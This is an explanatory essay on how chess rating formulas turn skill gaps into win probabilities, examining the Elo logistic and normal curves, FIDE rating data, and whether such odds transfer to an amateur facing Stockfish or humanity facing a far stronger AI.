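# How win probability depends on skill gaps in games, and what that implies for a much weaker side

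## The question and the basic terms

In chess and other games of skill, the better player usually wins, and rating systems convert the difference in strength between two players into a probability of winning. Many recorded games are available to check that probability when the players are close in strength. The same formula still gives a probability when they are very far apart, but few or no games exist to test it. Writers on artificial intelligence are interested in these probabilities because some writers compare people facing a far more capable machine to an amateur facing a grandmaster.

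In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimated his chances against much stronger players. He put his own rating at about 1100. The usual calculation gave him a chance of 1 in 500 against a master rated 2200, 1 in 24,000 against Magnus Carlsen (2853), then the top human player, and 1 in 1.3 million against Stockfish 14 (3549), a chess program far stronger than any human. He called such estimates somewhat crude at very large differences in skill, and guessed that his real chance against Stockfish was much lower, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in its code.

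No one has measured the 1 in 1.3 million chance by playing games. titotal did play Stockfish, but in every game he describes, the program started with pieces missing. If the calculated chance is right, he would have to play an average of 1.3 million games from the normal starting position to see one success, which would take about 25 years of nonstop play at ten minutes a game. If he lost every game, he would need nearly four million losses to say with 95% confidence that his chance was no better than calculated.

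### Games, scores and ratings

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Under the International Chess Federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022), a player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. A player who resigns loses, and a player who runs out of time usually loses too. The game is a draw if the player to move has no legal move but the king is not under attack (stalemate), if neither side can possibly checkmate the other, or if the players agree to a draw. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so the two players' scores always add up to 1.

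From this comes the quantity that rating systems actually predict, the expected score:

expected score = probability of a win + ½ × probability of a draw

A player with an expected score of 0.75 might win three games in four and lose the fourth, or win half the games and draw the other half. This difference matters for the opening case because the usual calculation gives an expected score, which titotal, like many people, reads as a chance of victory. An expected score of 1 in 1.3 million could mean one win in 1.3 million games, or no wins and one draw in every 650,000.

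The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A player with odds of 10 to 1 in their favour has a probability of winning of 10/11, or about 91%. When the probability is tiny, the odds are nearly equal to it. Chess players also use "odds" for pieces that the stronger side gives up before the game starts, and titotal writes both of his "odds" of beating Stockfish and of "odds of a queen". "Handicap" is a clearer word for the missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a recent example, in which 19 strong players faced a program that mostly played without one of its rooks.

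A program that plays chess or another board game is called an engine. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the engine Stockfish looks several moves ahead, gives each position it reaches a numerical score, and searches for the sequence of moves that leaves it in the best position against the opponent's best replies. It also discards most possible moves early, because it would be impossible to search all of them to any great depth.

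A rating is a number inferred from a player's results, not directly from the quality of their moves. Under FIDE's rating regulations (2023), a new player gets a published rating after at least five games against rated opponents. The rating then rises when the player scores more than expected from the ratings and falls when they score less. The regulations call the scale "an arbitrary one", and only differences between ratings are meaningful. The rating gap is the difference between two players' ratings, in points. In FIDE's table, a gap of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of 0.76 for the stronger player.

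We can also infer a rating gap from a score. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match between two engines that ends with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The victory is convincing, but because of the many draws the winner scores only 58.5 out of 100, which implies a rating gap of about 60 points by FIDE's table.

The rating gap can't be inferred from a perfect score. A player who loses every game might be 800 points weaker than the opponent or 3,000 points weaker, and the results would look the same. FIDE therefore treats the gap as indeterminate and prints 800 as a notional value. Its table of expected scores, which has two decimal places, gives the stronger player 1.0 and the weaker one zero once the gap passes 735 points. So a grandmaster rated 2650 gains nothing by beating a 1900 player, as ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* points out, but loses 5 points for a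 draw and 10 for a defeat. The table's expected score for the opening case is zero.

### Where 1100 and 3549 come from

Two ratings can be compared only if they come from the same pool, which is a group of players linked by games, directly or through common opponents. The two ratings in the opening case come from different pools.

The 1100 comes from two ratings on the chess website Lichess, 1200 in blitz (very fast games) and 1600 in rapid (somewhat slower ones), which an online calculator converted to the FIDE scale. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a commenter with a FIDE rating of about 1500 doubted that such conversions mean much. He tried another converter, based on a survey of Reddit users, and got values including 1005 and 869 for the same blitz rating.

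titotal gives no source for the 3549 rating, but it is very close to Stockfish 14's rating on the list kept by CCRL, a team of testers who play engines against each other. *Stockfish 14 64-bit 4CPU Gauntlet for CCRL 40/15* (Banks, 2021) reported a rating of 3550 in August 2021, with a margin of 22 points either way, from 606 games. *Stockfish 14.1 64-bit 4CPU Gauntlet for CCRL 40/15* (Banks, 2021) put Stockfish 14 at 3547 by November, from 702 games. Within the list, there is little reason to distrust these narrow margins. In the August figures, Stockfish 14 scored 69% against engines that were on average about 115 points weaker. But the list includes only programs, so the 22-point margin covers the uncertainty about Stockfish's place among engines but does not cover the uncertainty about how the list's ratings compare with people's.

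That second uncertainty is hard to remove. Putting two pools on one scale requires an anchor, a player or group of players rated in both. When engines were weaker, human opponents could be the anchor. In a reply in the forum thread *Real engine ELO*, opened by De Billoëz (2026), John Kominek cites a record of how the keepers of SSDF, an older engine list, repeatedly lowered their ratings to match human ones, by about 70 points in 1989 and by another 100 in 2000. The Stockfish developers now regard matching engine ratings to human ones as almost impossible, because a human would have to play the engine long enough to get at least a few draws and wins.

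The same engine can have different ratings on different lists. De Billoëz started the thread because Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3800 in blitz and 3600 in rapid, and he concluded that at least one of the ratings had to be wrong. Kominek replied that the two lists are unconnected pools, so each can accurately reflect its own games even if the numbers differ.

The human rating scale also changes. FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) announced a one-time increase for everyone rated between 1000 and 2000. According to a press release carried by ChessBase, each of these players gained 40% of the difference between their old rating and 2000, so a player rated 1100 moved to 1460 on 1 March 2024. Using 1460 instead of 1100 in the calculation raises the chance against Stockfish from 1 in 1.3 million to about 1 in 167,000, roughly eight times higher, even though neither the player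 nor the engine has changed. FIDE made the change to improve its ratings, so the later estimate may well be the better one, but neither estimate comes from games against Stockfish.

### Three claims inside one number

Someone who quotes a figure like 1 in 1.3 million is usually making several claims at once, and they need quite different evidence.

The ranking claim is that the more skilled side usually wins. It needs the least evidence, since a few dozen games will show it if two players are far apart. The claim can be circular, though. If "more skilled" only means "higher rated", and ratings come from wins, then it is close to true by construction for the games that produced the ratings. It becomes a real prediction when ratings from one set of games forecast the results of another, or when somebody judges skill by some means other than results. The claim also assumes that results are at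 least roughly transitive, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. In the match described in the announcement of Stockfish 14, the new version won four times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous one. This supports the ranking claim for those two programs, but it doesn't show how either would fare against a third opponent with a different style.

The numerical claim assigns the weaker side a specific small chance of winning at a given rating gap. Someone could correctly predict that titotal would lose to Stockfish and still misjudge titotal's chance of winning by a factor of a thousand. Testing the number directly would take enough games at that gap for the weaker side to win several times. A chance of 1 in 100 would require roughly a thousand games, which is feasible, but a chance of 1 in 1.3 million would require millions, far more than a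 human could play.

The alternative is to build a ladder in which players rated 1100 meet players rated 1500, those meet players rated 1900, and so on up to the engine, with each gap small enough to measure. To rely on the ladder, one has to show that the steps combine as the formula assumes, and rule out or estimate other ways for the weaker side to score. One such way is the bug titotal mentions. If a program crashes or misbehaves once in a hundred thousand games, and the rules count that as a loss, then an estimated chance of 1 in 1.3 million is wrong however well the formula describes chess.

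The transfer claim is that a number obtained in a game also holds for a conflict outside it. In titotal's account, Robert Miles compared humanity fighting an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities across the whole range of human thought) to an amateur at chess trying to beat a grandmaster. This comparison uses only the ranking claim. Attaching a probability from chess to it also requires the transfer claim. Supporting the transfer claim would take results from conflicts outside games in which someone had measured the difference in skill beforehand, or a good argument that the conflict shares the features on which the number depends. More chess games cannot supply that evidence. In chess both sides know the rules, see the whole board and begin with equal forces, but titotal notes that the real world has secret information, new technology and betrayal, and possibly a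 very large imbalance of resources.

It is unclear whether such differences make an advantage in intelligence matter more or less. One commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* thought the real world is so far beyond human ability that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive. Another replied that people act under great uncertainty in the real world, so an advantage might show only on average over a long time and matter little in a single contest, just as a clever person can hardly predict the weather a year ahead better than a less clever one.

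### What "gap" can mean

All of these claims speak of a gap between two sides, and the word covers at least three different things.

A gap in results is a difference in how often the two sides win, draw and lose. Ratings measure only this kind of gap, and a rating gap is an estimate of it.

A gap in inputs is a difference in what goes into the play, such as hours of study, time to think or computing power. titotal says that he never learned openings in detail or studied complex endgames, whereas his father played local tournaments and could play blindfolded, so study presumably explains some of the gap in strength between them. Inputs produce strength, but not at a fixed rate. Kominek, in the same thread as De Billoëz, let several versions of Stockfish search more and more positions per move. Versions 10 and 11 rose above 4000 rating points, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around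 3600. His match setup explains some of this difference, since at the higher settings each version played only against itself, and he had no doubt that version 15.1 would easily beat version 10 if both searched equally far. Even so, multiplying computing power by the same amount did not always add the same number of rating points.

A gap in general intelligence is a difference in the ability to reason and solve problems across many fields. Chess ratings do not measure this ability, and the player with the higher rating can have less of it. Stockfish plays only standard chess and a couple of close variants. By any ordinary understanding of general intelligence, titotal, who has a PhD and writes essays, is far ahead of Stockfish, although his chess rating is 2,449 points lower.

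How much intelligence affects results also depends on the game. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* gave the example of tic-tac-toe, which has so few positions that an ordinary person can learn to draw against any opponent, including AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Each side's expected score is then one half, however large the difference in intelligence.

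## How a rating formula turns a skill gap into a probability

The figure of 1 in 1.3 million depends only on the 2,449-point gap between titotal's rating and Stockfish's. The formula that converts this gap into a probability follows almost entirely from one assumption about how playing strengths combine.

### Strengths and odds

The assumption comes from the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wanted a fair way to rank chess players when some of them had met different opponents, or played more games, than others. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, gave each player a positive number, the player's strength, and assumed that a player of strength a beats a player of strength b with probability

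p = a / (a + b)

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at the same formula in 1952, and most people now call it the Bradley–Terry model. In *Introductory note to 1928*, Glickman writes that he knows of no version for chess earlier than Zermelo's. He adds that Zermelo asserted the formula without justifying it, although a rival model based on the bell curve appeared around the same time.

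The odds of winning, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, equal the ratio of the two strengths, a/b, so doubling everyone's strength does not change them. Zermelo's model has no draws, but he saw that you could count every game twice and treat a draw as one win and one loss. The formula then predicts the expected score instead of the chance of winning.

The University at Buffalo course notes *Chess Ratings* (2024) give two arguments for the assumption. One starts from each player's record against a typical opponent. If Anna's odds against that opponent are 9 to 1 and Ben's are 3 to 1, then Anna's odds against Ben should be 9 divided by 3, or 3 to 1. This rule sensibly gives equal players an even chance and a player who never beats anybody no chance. But other formulas, including the bell-curve model, also get these obvious cases right, so they are only weak support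 for the assumption.

The notes also describe a contest that would follow the formula. Suppose Anna handles a turn well 90% of the time and Ben 75%, and a turn decides the contest only if one of them does well and the other badly. Anna wins on 22.5% of turns (0.9 × 0.25) and Ben on 7.5% (0.75 × 0.1). On the other 70%, play continues. Anna therefore wins three times as often as Ben, as the ratio of their odds predicts. Chess is a little like this, since a game continues while both sides play well. But the effects of a mistake in chess last, and a small slip on move 10 can make another on move 30 fatal, so the turns aren't independent trials. I think the argument shows only that the formula is plausible for chess.

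### From strengths to rating points

Raw strengths are awkward to publish. Arpad Elo, a physics professor, designed the rating system that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960 and FIDE in 1970. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, calculates that if a novice has a strength of 1,000, an expert has 316,200 and a world champion about 17.8 million. He adds that such ratios do not flatter most players. Bradley and Terry had already recommended comparing the logarithms of strengths, in a passage that *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes. In the points that chess players use, the rating is

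R = 400 × log₁₀(a)

Adding a constant to everybody's rating makes no difference, because only gaps matter. To get the usual formula, turn the ratings back into strengths, a = 10^(R/400), and write D for the first player's rating minus the second's. The ratio b/a is then 10^(−D/400), and the first player's expected score is

E = a / (a + b) = 1 / (1 + b/a) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Statisticians call this S-shaped function a logistic curve. For titotal against Stockfish, D is −2,449, so the last term is 10^6.12, or about 1.3 million. E is therefore about 1 in 1.3 million.

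Because ratings are logarithms, adding gaps means multiplying odds. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, a gap of 800 to 100 to 1, and a gap of 1,200 to 1,000 to 1. If A's odds against B are a/b and B's odds against C are b/c, multiplying them cancels B's strength and leaves a/c, which the model takes to be A's odds against C. This rule lets someone calculate a chance for two players who have never met, but it is a substantial claim about chess that could be false.

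### Elo's original curve

Elo started from the idea that a player's performance varies from game to game around an average, and that whoever performs better on the day wins. He assumed that each player's performances follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 200 points, so about two-thirds of them fall within 200 points of the average. Elo admitted that nobody can objectively measure performance in a single game. He called it an abstraction and inferred it from results over many games.

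If each player's performance varies with a standard deviation of 200, the difference between two performances varies with a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283. The weaker player wins when the difference happens to fall on the wrong side of zero. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2015), in *Chess players' fame versus their merit*, write this out as an integral. For the weaker side at a gap of D points, it comes to

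E = (1/√π) × ∫ e^(−t²) dt, from t = D/400 to infinity

With a 400-point gap, for example, the weaker player has to beat expectations by at least 400/283, or 1.41, standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the probability of that is 7.9%.

The number 400 in the logistic formula comes from matching it to this older curve. Players were already used to classes 200 points wide. On the normal curve, a 200-point gap gives the stronger player odds of 3.17 to 1, which is close to the square root of 10 (3.162). If 200 points multiply the odds by √10, then 400 points multiply them by 10, and the two curves nearly agree at a 200-point gap. Elo called the match fortuitous. The University at Buffalo notes suggest that he also wanted 200 points to stand for a score of 75%, and accepted 76% to keep the numbers round.

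FIDE's table still uses the normal curve. Its 735-point limit is the rating difference at which Elo's normal table reaches an expected score of 1.00. His logistic table, with the same rounding, reaches 1.00 only above 920 points.

### Where the curves separate

The table gives the weaker side's expected score under both curves.

| Rating gap | Logistic curve | Normal curve | Logistic divided by normal |
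|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 24% | 1.0 |
| 400 | 9.1% | 7.9% | 1.2 |
| 800 | 1% | 0.23% | 4.2 |
| 1,600 | 1 in 10,000 | about 8 in a billion | 13,000 |
| 2,449 | 1 in 1.3 million | about 2 in 10^18 | 300 billion |

Most games have rating gaps in the top rows, where the choice of curve hardly matters. But at the gap between titotal and Stockfish, the two curves give probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 100 billion.

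As the rating gap grows, the logistic and normal curves give increasingly different expected scores for the weaker side. On the logistic curve, once the gap is large, every additional 400 points divides that score by about 10. On the normal curve, the divisor keeps growing. Increasing the gap from 400 to 800 points divides the score by 34, from 800 to 1,200 by 212, and from 1,200 to 1,600 by about 1,400.

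Details that Elo could safely ignore near the middle of the normal curve also have a large effect at its far end. He noted that if one player's performances vary twice as much as the other's, the spread of the difference rises only from 1.41 to 1.49 times the average spread. This raises the weaker side's expected score from 24% to 25% at a gap of 200 points, but multiplies it by about 45 at a gap of 2,449 points.

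Elo thought the logistic curve was probably the better description at large gaps. Physical scientists had known for almost a century that large measurement errors occur more often than the normal distribution predicts. One reason is that a long series of measurements usually mixes groups with different spreads, and Elo pointed out that tournament results do too. There are two other good reasons to prefer the logistic curve, though neither is evidence of how often amateurs beat grandmasters. It is easier to program, and Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, proves that for games without draws it is the only curve for which Elo's method of updating ratings is also a standard statistical procedure (maximum likelihood, fitted one game at a time).

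Elo also worked out how to test the two curves fairly. The test needs four players, each rated 200 points below the last. The curves agree at a 200-point gap, so this spacing favours neither. For the top and bottom players, who are 600 points apart, the normal curve predicts that the stronger will score 98.3% and the logistic curve predicts 96.9%. Over 100 games, the predictions differ by 1.4 points in the match score, about the size of ordinary random variation. Over 1,000 games, they differ by 13.6 points, with random variation of about 4. No two people will play a match that long under constant conditions, so each "player" would have to be a composite of many people with similar ratings, and Elo didn't have enough reliable games at large gaps to build them. *The origin and accuracy of ELO rating* (Levanzov, 2026) reports that later research favoured the logistic curve, though such research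 can only use gaps at which people actually play.

### What is true by construction

Either curve can be run backwards. Given a score, the logistic formula returns a gap:

D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

The formula defines a gap of 800 points as one where the weaker player scores, on average, one point in 101 games against the stronger. So it is true by definition, rather than a finding about chess, that a large rating gap means a small chance.

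The way federations update ratings has the same effect. After each game,

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. Take two players 400 points apart, with K at 20. When the weaker player wins, he gains 18.2 points and his opponent loses the same amount. When the stronger player wins, only 1.8 points change hands. If the weaker player wins one game in eleven, the gains and losses cancel and the gap stays at 400. If he wins more often, the gap shrinks until they cancel again. With only two players, the ratings will settle on a gap that matches their results, whichever curve the federation has chosen. Elo concluded that one can't take ratings produced with one curve and use them to test it against another.

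A third player makes the model testable. Suppose A scores 10 out of 11 against B, and B scores 10 out of 11 against C. These results fix both gaps, which determine the model's prediction for C against A. The logistic curve predicts that C will score 1 point in 101 games, while the normal curve predicts 1 in about 264. Games between A and C would test both predictions. Ten players form 45 pairings, but the model has only nine gaps to adjust, so the other 36 pairings can serve as tests. The model would fail these tests if some weaker players reliably beat particular stronger ones.

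Another assumption of the model is that a single curve fits the whole scale, so that a 200-point gap gives the same probability between two beginners as between two grandmasters. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this. Szczecinski mentions models in which the result depends on the average strength of the two players as well as the gap between them. If such a model were right for chess, nobody could attach a probability to a gap of 2,449 points without knowing where on the scale it lies.

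### Chains from people to engines

The empirical claims matter most for players who never meet. Glickman's condition for a set of results to determine every player's strength is that, however the players are split into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. If one group has lost every game against the other, the estimated ratio of its strength to the other's goes to zero, which is an infinite gap in rating points. Bayesian methods keep the gap finite by assuming a distribution of strengths in advance, but if one side has never scored, the estimated gap depends heavily on that assumption.

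People against today's Stockfish come close to failing Glickman's condition, so the gap between them can only be estimated through the ladder of intermediate players. Going from 1100 to 3550 in steps of 350 points would require players at 1450, 1800, 2150, 2500, 2850 and 3200. At each step, the weaker player should score about 12%. The link between people and engines depends mostly on old games that people played against weaker engines. Above that link, engines only need to play each other.

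When two groups of players rarely play each other, their ratings can stop being comparable. Levanzov describes young players in Kazakhstan and Australia who improve together while playing mostly within their own group. Their games only move rating points around within the group, so the average rating stays the same as they improve, and they turn out to be underrated when they play abroad. Engines and people now rarely play each other either, so their ratings can diverge in the same way.

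Suppose the rating gap at each rung of the ladder is estimated from 100 games, with no draws. The weaker player should score about 12 points, give or take 3, which makes the estimated gap uncertain by about 54 rating points. Over seven rungs, some of these errors cancel, and the total gap is uncertain by about 143 points. On the logistic curve, an error of that size multiplies or divides the final chance by 2.3.

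Errors in the same direction add up. If each of the ladder's seven rungs is overstated by 50 points, the total gap is overstated by 350 points, and the amateur's true chance is 7.5 times the calculated one. An error at the crossing from human to engine ratings shifts every engine's rating by the same amount. Lowering all the engine ratings by 170 points, the combined size of SSDF's two corrections, would multiply the amateur's chance by 2.7.

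Errors in the same direction are to be expected because ratings are estimates. When two ratings are far apart, part of the gap is usually luck. The higher-rated player has probably been slightly lucky lately and the lower-rated one slightly unlucky, so the weaker side does better than the gap suggests. Szczecinski simulated a league of 30 players and found that the curve that best predicted results was 1.13 times as wide as the nominal one when K averaged 20, and 1.45 times as wide when K was 60. He thinks the same effect explains why the chess statistician Jeff Sonas found a curve about 1.25 times as wide as the official one in real games. That stretch probably doesn't continue out to 2,449 points, where an error of 50 points or so is a much smaller part of the gap, but if it did, the chance against Stockfish would be 1 in 79,000.

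These errors are all small compared with the effect of the choice of curve, and a better ladder does not remove that choice. Suppose the weaker player on each of the seven rungs scores exactly 11.8%. The logistic curve converts this to 350 points a rung and the normal curve to 336, for totals of 2,450 and about 2,350. Those totals are close, but they give the player at the bottom very different chances against the engine at the top: 1 in 1.3 million on the logistic curve and about 1 in 20 quadrillion on the normal one. Single-rung results cannot show which curve fits better, because both match them exactly. Games that skip rungs could show this, because across three rungs the weaker player should score about 1 point in 420 games on the logistic curve and 1 in 5,400 on the normal one.

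## What chess results show when the rating gap is large

Until FIDE began collecting the result of every rated game in the late 2000s, anyone checking the expected scores had to use incomplete collections of games. Statisticians have since compared millions of results with FIDE's table. Games are plentiful for rating gaps of up to about 400 points and scarce for gaps beyond 700.

### Favourites score less than predicted

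Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, analysed 1.54 million games played between October 2007 and August 2010, nearly all the games FIDE rated in that period. Higher-rated players scored less than the table predicts. With a 180-point advantage they scored 70% instead of 73%, and with a 240-point advantage 76% instead of 80%. The table gives 76% for a gap of 200 points, so 240 published points were worth about 200. Sonas found the same ratio throughout the data, so the true gap was about 0.83 of the published one.

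Games quickly become rarer as the rating gap grows. Favourites scored 88.2% in the 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, and 98.1% in the 53 games with a gap of exactly 700. When Sonas grouped the games into bands 10 points wide, favourites with an advantage of 700, 800 or 900 points typically scored between 98% and 100%.

Sonas used these games to test whether chess is chaotic enough to put a ceiling on the favourite's expected score, however strong the favourite is. If so, the weaker player would keep a minimum chance at any rating gap, and the calculated 1 in 1.3 million for titotal against Stockfish could be far too low. The scores did not appear to level off below 98%, which rules out a low ceiling. Sonas did see some evidence that a favourite 800 points ahead shouldn't expect more than 99%, but he had too few games to be sure. He could not have detected a ceiling of 99.9% in his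 data, and such a ceiling would give titotal an expected score of 1 in 1,000.

Once Sonas had multiplied all the rating gaps by 0.83, FIDE's curve fitted the results well, but this doesn't settle whether the normal or the logistic curve is right at large gaps. After the same reduction, published gaps of 700 to 900 points give predicted scores of 96.6% to 98.7% on the logistic curve and 98.0% to 99.6% on the normal curve. The observed scores are slightly closer to the normal curve, but a few more draws would change that.

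Sonas's own earlier work shows that a formula fitted to strong players' games can fail for players in general. In 2002 he had proposed replacing the curve with a straight line that gave the favourite an expected score of 99.67% at a gap of 425 points, but he had studied only the strongest players. In the 2011 data, games between players rated above 2200 also follow a straight line, but in the full data, favourites 400 points ahead scored only 88%.

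By the early 2020s the favourites' shortfall had grown. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, reported to FIDE that over the previous five years favourites with a 200-point advantage had scored 68%, the expected score for a gap of only about 130 points. He also calculated performance ratings for groups of players, meaning the ratings at which their actual results would have been the expected ones. Players rated near 1000 were expected to score 8% against opponents rated near 1400, but they scored 19%, for a performance rating of 1144. Against the same opponents, players rated near 2000 had a performance rating of 1731. The two groups' ratings were about 1,000 points apart, but their performance ratings were fewer than 600 points apart. Results in games between masters were closer to the expected scores.

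In two smaller analyses, favourites also scored less than the Elo formula predicts. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, used about 2.1 million games played since 1990 by people rated at least 2000. He subtracted the predicted score from the actual score for each game and fitted a regression to the differences. Moving first was worth about 35 rating points, and players did better than predicted against higher-rated opponents. For a player rated 2400 playing white against Carlsen, then rated 2872, the Elo formula gives an expected score of 6%. Berg's regression raises it to about 15%, although he warns that Carlsen is at the extreme end of the data.

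Ostasiewicz (2024), in *Evaluation of the Elo Rating System*, tested Elo's logistic formula on the 2022 Chess Olympiad in Chennai, where national teams of very different strengths played each other. The formula fit best when its constant was 512 instead of 400, so players scored as if the rating gap were about 78% of the published one. For gaps above 600 points, the best-fitting constant rose sharply, so the heaviest favourites fell even further short of their predicted scores. Ostasiewicz suggests that strong players underestimate weak opponents and don't try their hardest, but her data included few games with gaps that large.

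### Why the published gaps are too wide

Luck in the ratings causes part of the shortfall. In Szczecinski's simulated league, it stretched the scale by 13% or 45%, depending on how fast the ratings moved. Sonas's 2011 data imply a stretch of 20%, so luck could account for much of that stretch. If 1,000 published points are worth only 600, the stretch is 67%, and luck is unlikely to be the only cause.

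Sonas mainly blames the formula that sets a player's first rating. Between 2010 and 2013, newcomers who started in the 1100s gained an average of 22 points in their first 15 games, so their first ratings were probably too low. Those who started above 2000 lost points, although many of them must have been young and still improving. A first rating can depend on only a few games, so one good or bad tournament can make it much too high or too low.

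Ratings that are too low now do more harm, because so many players start near the bottom. An underrated junior takes points from an established opponent, who becomes slightly underrated and takes points from the next opponent. Sonas found the effect at the top of the list, where the number of players rated 2200 or higher stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 every January from 2010 to 2024, while the number below 1800 kept growing. It seems unlikely that almost none of those newcomers reached master strength.

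Players rated between 1500 and 1700 did better than expected against stronger opponents and worse than expected against weaker ones. If the whole group were underrated, it would have done better than expected against both, so the pattern can't be explained as accurately rated adults losing to underrated children. Sonas concludes that the scale as a whole is too spread out.

FIDE's 400-point rule may also have widened the rating scale. When FIDE updates ratings, it treats any gap above 400 points as 400, so the favourite's expected score never exceeds 92%. A grandmaster whose update constant K is 10 therefore gains at least 0.8 points for every win, however weak the opponent. A commenter on Sonas's article argued that this might explain the entire error, because favourites who scored more than 92% against much weaker players became slightly overrated.

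This effect is real, but it occurs only when favourites actually score more than 92%. Under Sonas's 2011 factor, that requires a published gap of about 480 points. Between 400 and 480 points, favourites still lost rating points on average despite the rule. The rule also can't explain why newcomers' first ratings were wrong.

The reader wanted to see results from a period without the rule, and FIDE came close to providing one. According to *Repairing the FIDE Standard Elo rating system* (Smerdon, 2023), FIDE decided in January 2022 to let players benefit from the rule only once per tournament, and about 24,000 players lost points as a result. Ratings in Sonas's data were more stretched in 2021–2023 than in any earlier period. This is some evidence against the rule as the main cause, but not strong evidence, because old ratings take time to adjust and the pandemic had also disrupted play.

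FIDE removed the once-per-tournament limit in March 2024. Since 1 October 2025, the cap has applied only to players rated below 2650, and the full rating gap counts for the roughly 70 players at or above that level. A few weeks before that change, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gained nine points from 11 wins against players rated as low as 1800, ChessBase reports. Under the new rule, he lost 3.4 points despite scoring 5½ out of 6 at a tournament in Canada, according to *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025).

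### The compression of March 2024

On 1 March 2024, FIDE made the one-time rating increase that was Sonas's main proposal. It shrank the gap between any two players rated below 2000 to 60% of its former size. *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* reports that the increase affected about 350,000 players, or up to 85% of all rated players. FIDE also changed the formula for first ratings. According to ChessBase, it now adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 to a newcomer's results, which pulls extreme first ratings towards the middle.

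*Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) is the largest study of results on a scale similar to the new one, with 7.67 million games from January 2016 to April 2023. Milvang fitted one logistic curve to White's chance of winning and another to Black's, and treated the remainder as the chance of a draw. Both curves shift with the players' average rating. The model's expected scores stay close to those from the official formula up to gaps of 600 points.

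This agreement is weaker evidence than one would expect from so many games. All the games predate the compression, so Milvang rescaled the ratings below 2000. He multiplied each rating's distance from 2000 by a factor that fell from 0.67 for the earliest games to 0.57 for the latest, because the ratings had become more stretched over time. The study therefore shows that the formula works tolerably well after a correction designed to make the ratings representative, but it didn't test how well ratings issued since March 2024 predict results.

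Ostasiewicz's games also predate the compression. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025) followed the rating list after it and found that the average rating fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025. The decline might mean that the old problem is returning, or only that many weak players are joining. Telling which would require comparing the new ratings with game results.

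### Whether the gap alone is enough

The official formula gives the same expected score for a given rating gap at every level of play. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) allows the effect of a gap to vary with level by estimating results as a flexible function of both players' ratings. It uses 3.9 million games played between March 2015 and November 2023.

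In the study, the favourite's expected score at a given rating gap depended on the players' level. Before the pandemic, a favourite with a 200-point advantage had an expected score of 0.678 when the two players' average rating was 1700, and 0.723 when it was 2300. On the logistic curve, these scores correspond to gaps of about 129 and 167 points. Some of this difference presumably came from the stretching that FIDE has since tried to correct. After the pandemic, the favourite's expected score at the same gap was a further 0.014 to 0.030 lower, although the change was much smaller, and sometimes reversed, among pairs of players who had met in both periods.

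Milvang's model suggests that the players' level also matters at larger gaps. His formulas give a 1500 player an expected score of 2.8% against a 2100 player, and a 2000 player 3.6% against a 2600 player. But the 2000 player wins less often, in about 0.9% of games compared with 1.3% for the 1500 player, because more of the 2000 player's score comes from draws.

Berg repeated his analysis on nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900 and found that the weaker engine did worse than the formula predicts, whereas weaker human players had done better. On the ladder from an amateur to Stockfish, the published gaps are therefore too wide on the human part and apparently too narrow on the engine part. Correcting the human gaps raises the amateur's calculated chance, but correcting the engine gaps lowers it, so multiplying the entire 2,449-point gap by 0.83 or 0.6 would be a mistake.

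### Recorded upsets

Players sometimes beat opponents rated far above them. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (Acher and Esnault, 2016) lists three such wins from a collection of 4.78 million games in public databases. A player rated 1551 beat one rated 2573, a player rated 1833 beat one rated 2710, and a player rated 2018 beat former world champion Viswanathan Anand, who was then rated 2794.

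If the records are correct, the chance of an upset at a gap of 1,022 points is greater than zero. To estimate how much greater, we would need to know how many games at that gap the favourite won, which Acher and Esnault don't report. The logistic curve predicts an expected score of about 1 in 360 for the 1551 player. One upset in 360 such games would match that prediction, while one in 36,000 would mean the prediction is a hundred times too high. We can infer little from the total size of the collection about the number of games at gaps of about 1,000 points, because most of its games are between players less than 100 points apart.

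Acher and Esnault present the three games as curiosities. The games were chosen because they were surprising, so they can't be used to calculate how often such upsets happen. In a collection of nearly five million games, a few will also have the wrong rating, the wrong result or a player confused with a namesake. Many of these errors look like enormous upsets, so anyone searching for enormous upsets will find them first. Some real upsets also happen in unusual conditions. A grandmaster who plays 30 amateurs at once in an exhibition, for example, is much easier to beat than you would expect from the rating.

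ChessBase reports a complete count over a fixed period from Sonas's research, which avoids the selection problem. Between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated 2600 to 2799 played 199 games against opponents rated below 2000 and scored 192 points, or 96.5%, leaving seven points for the weaker players. FIDE's table predicts about four points for the weaker players even if every gap were 600 points, the smallest possible here.

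### Where the data end

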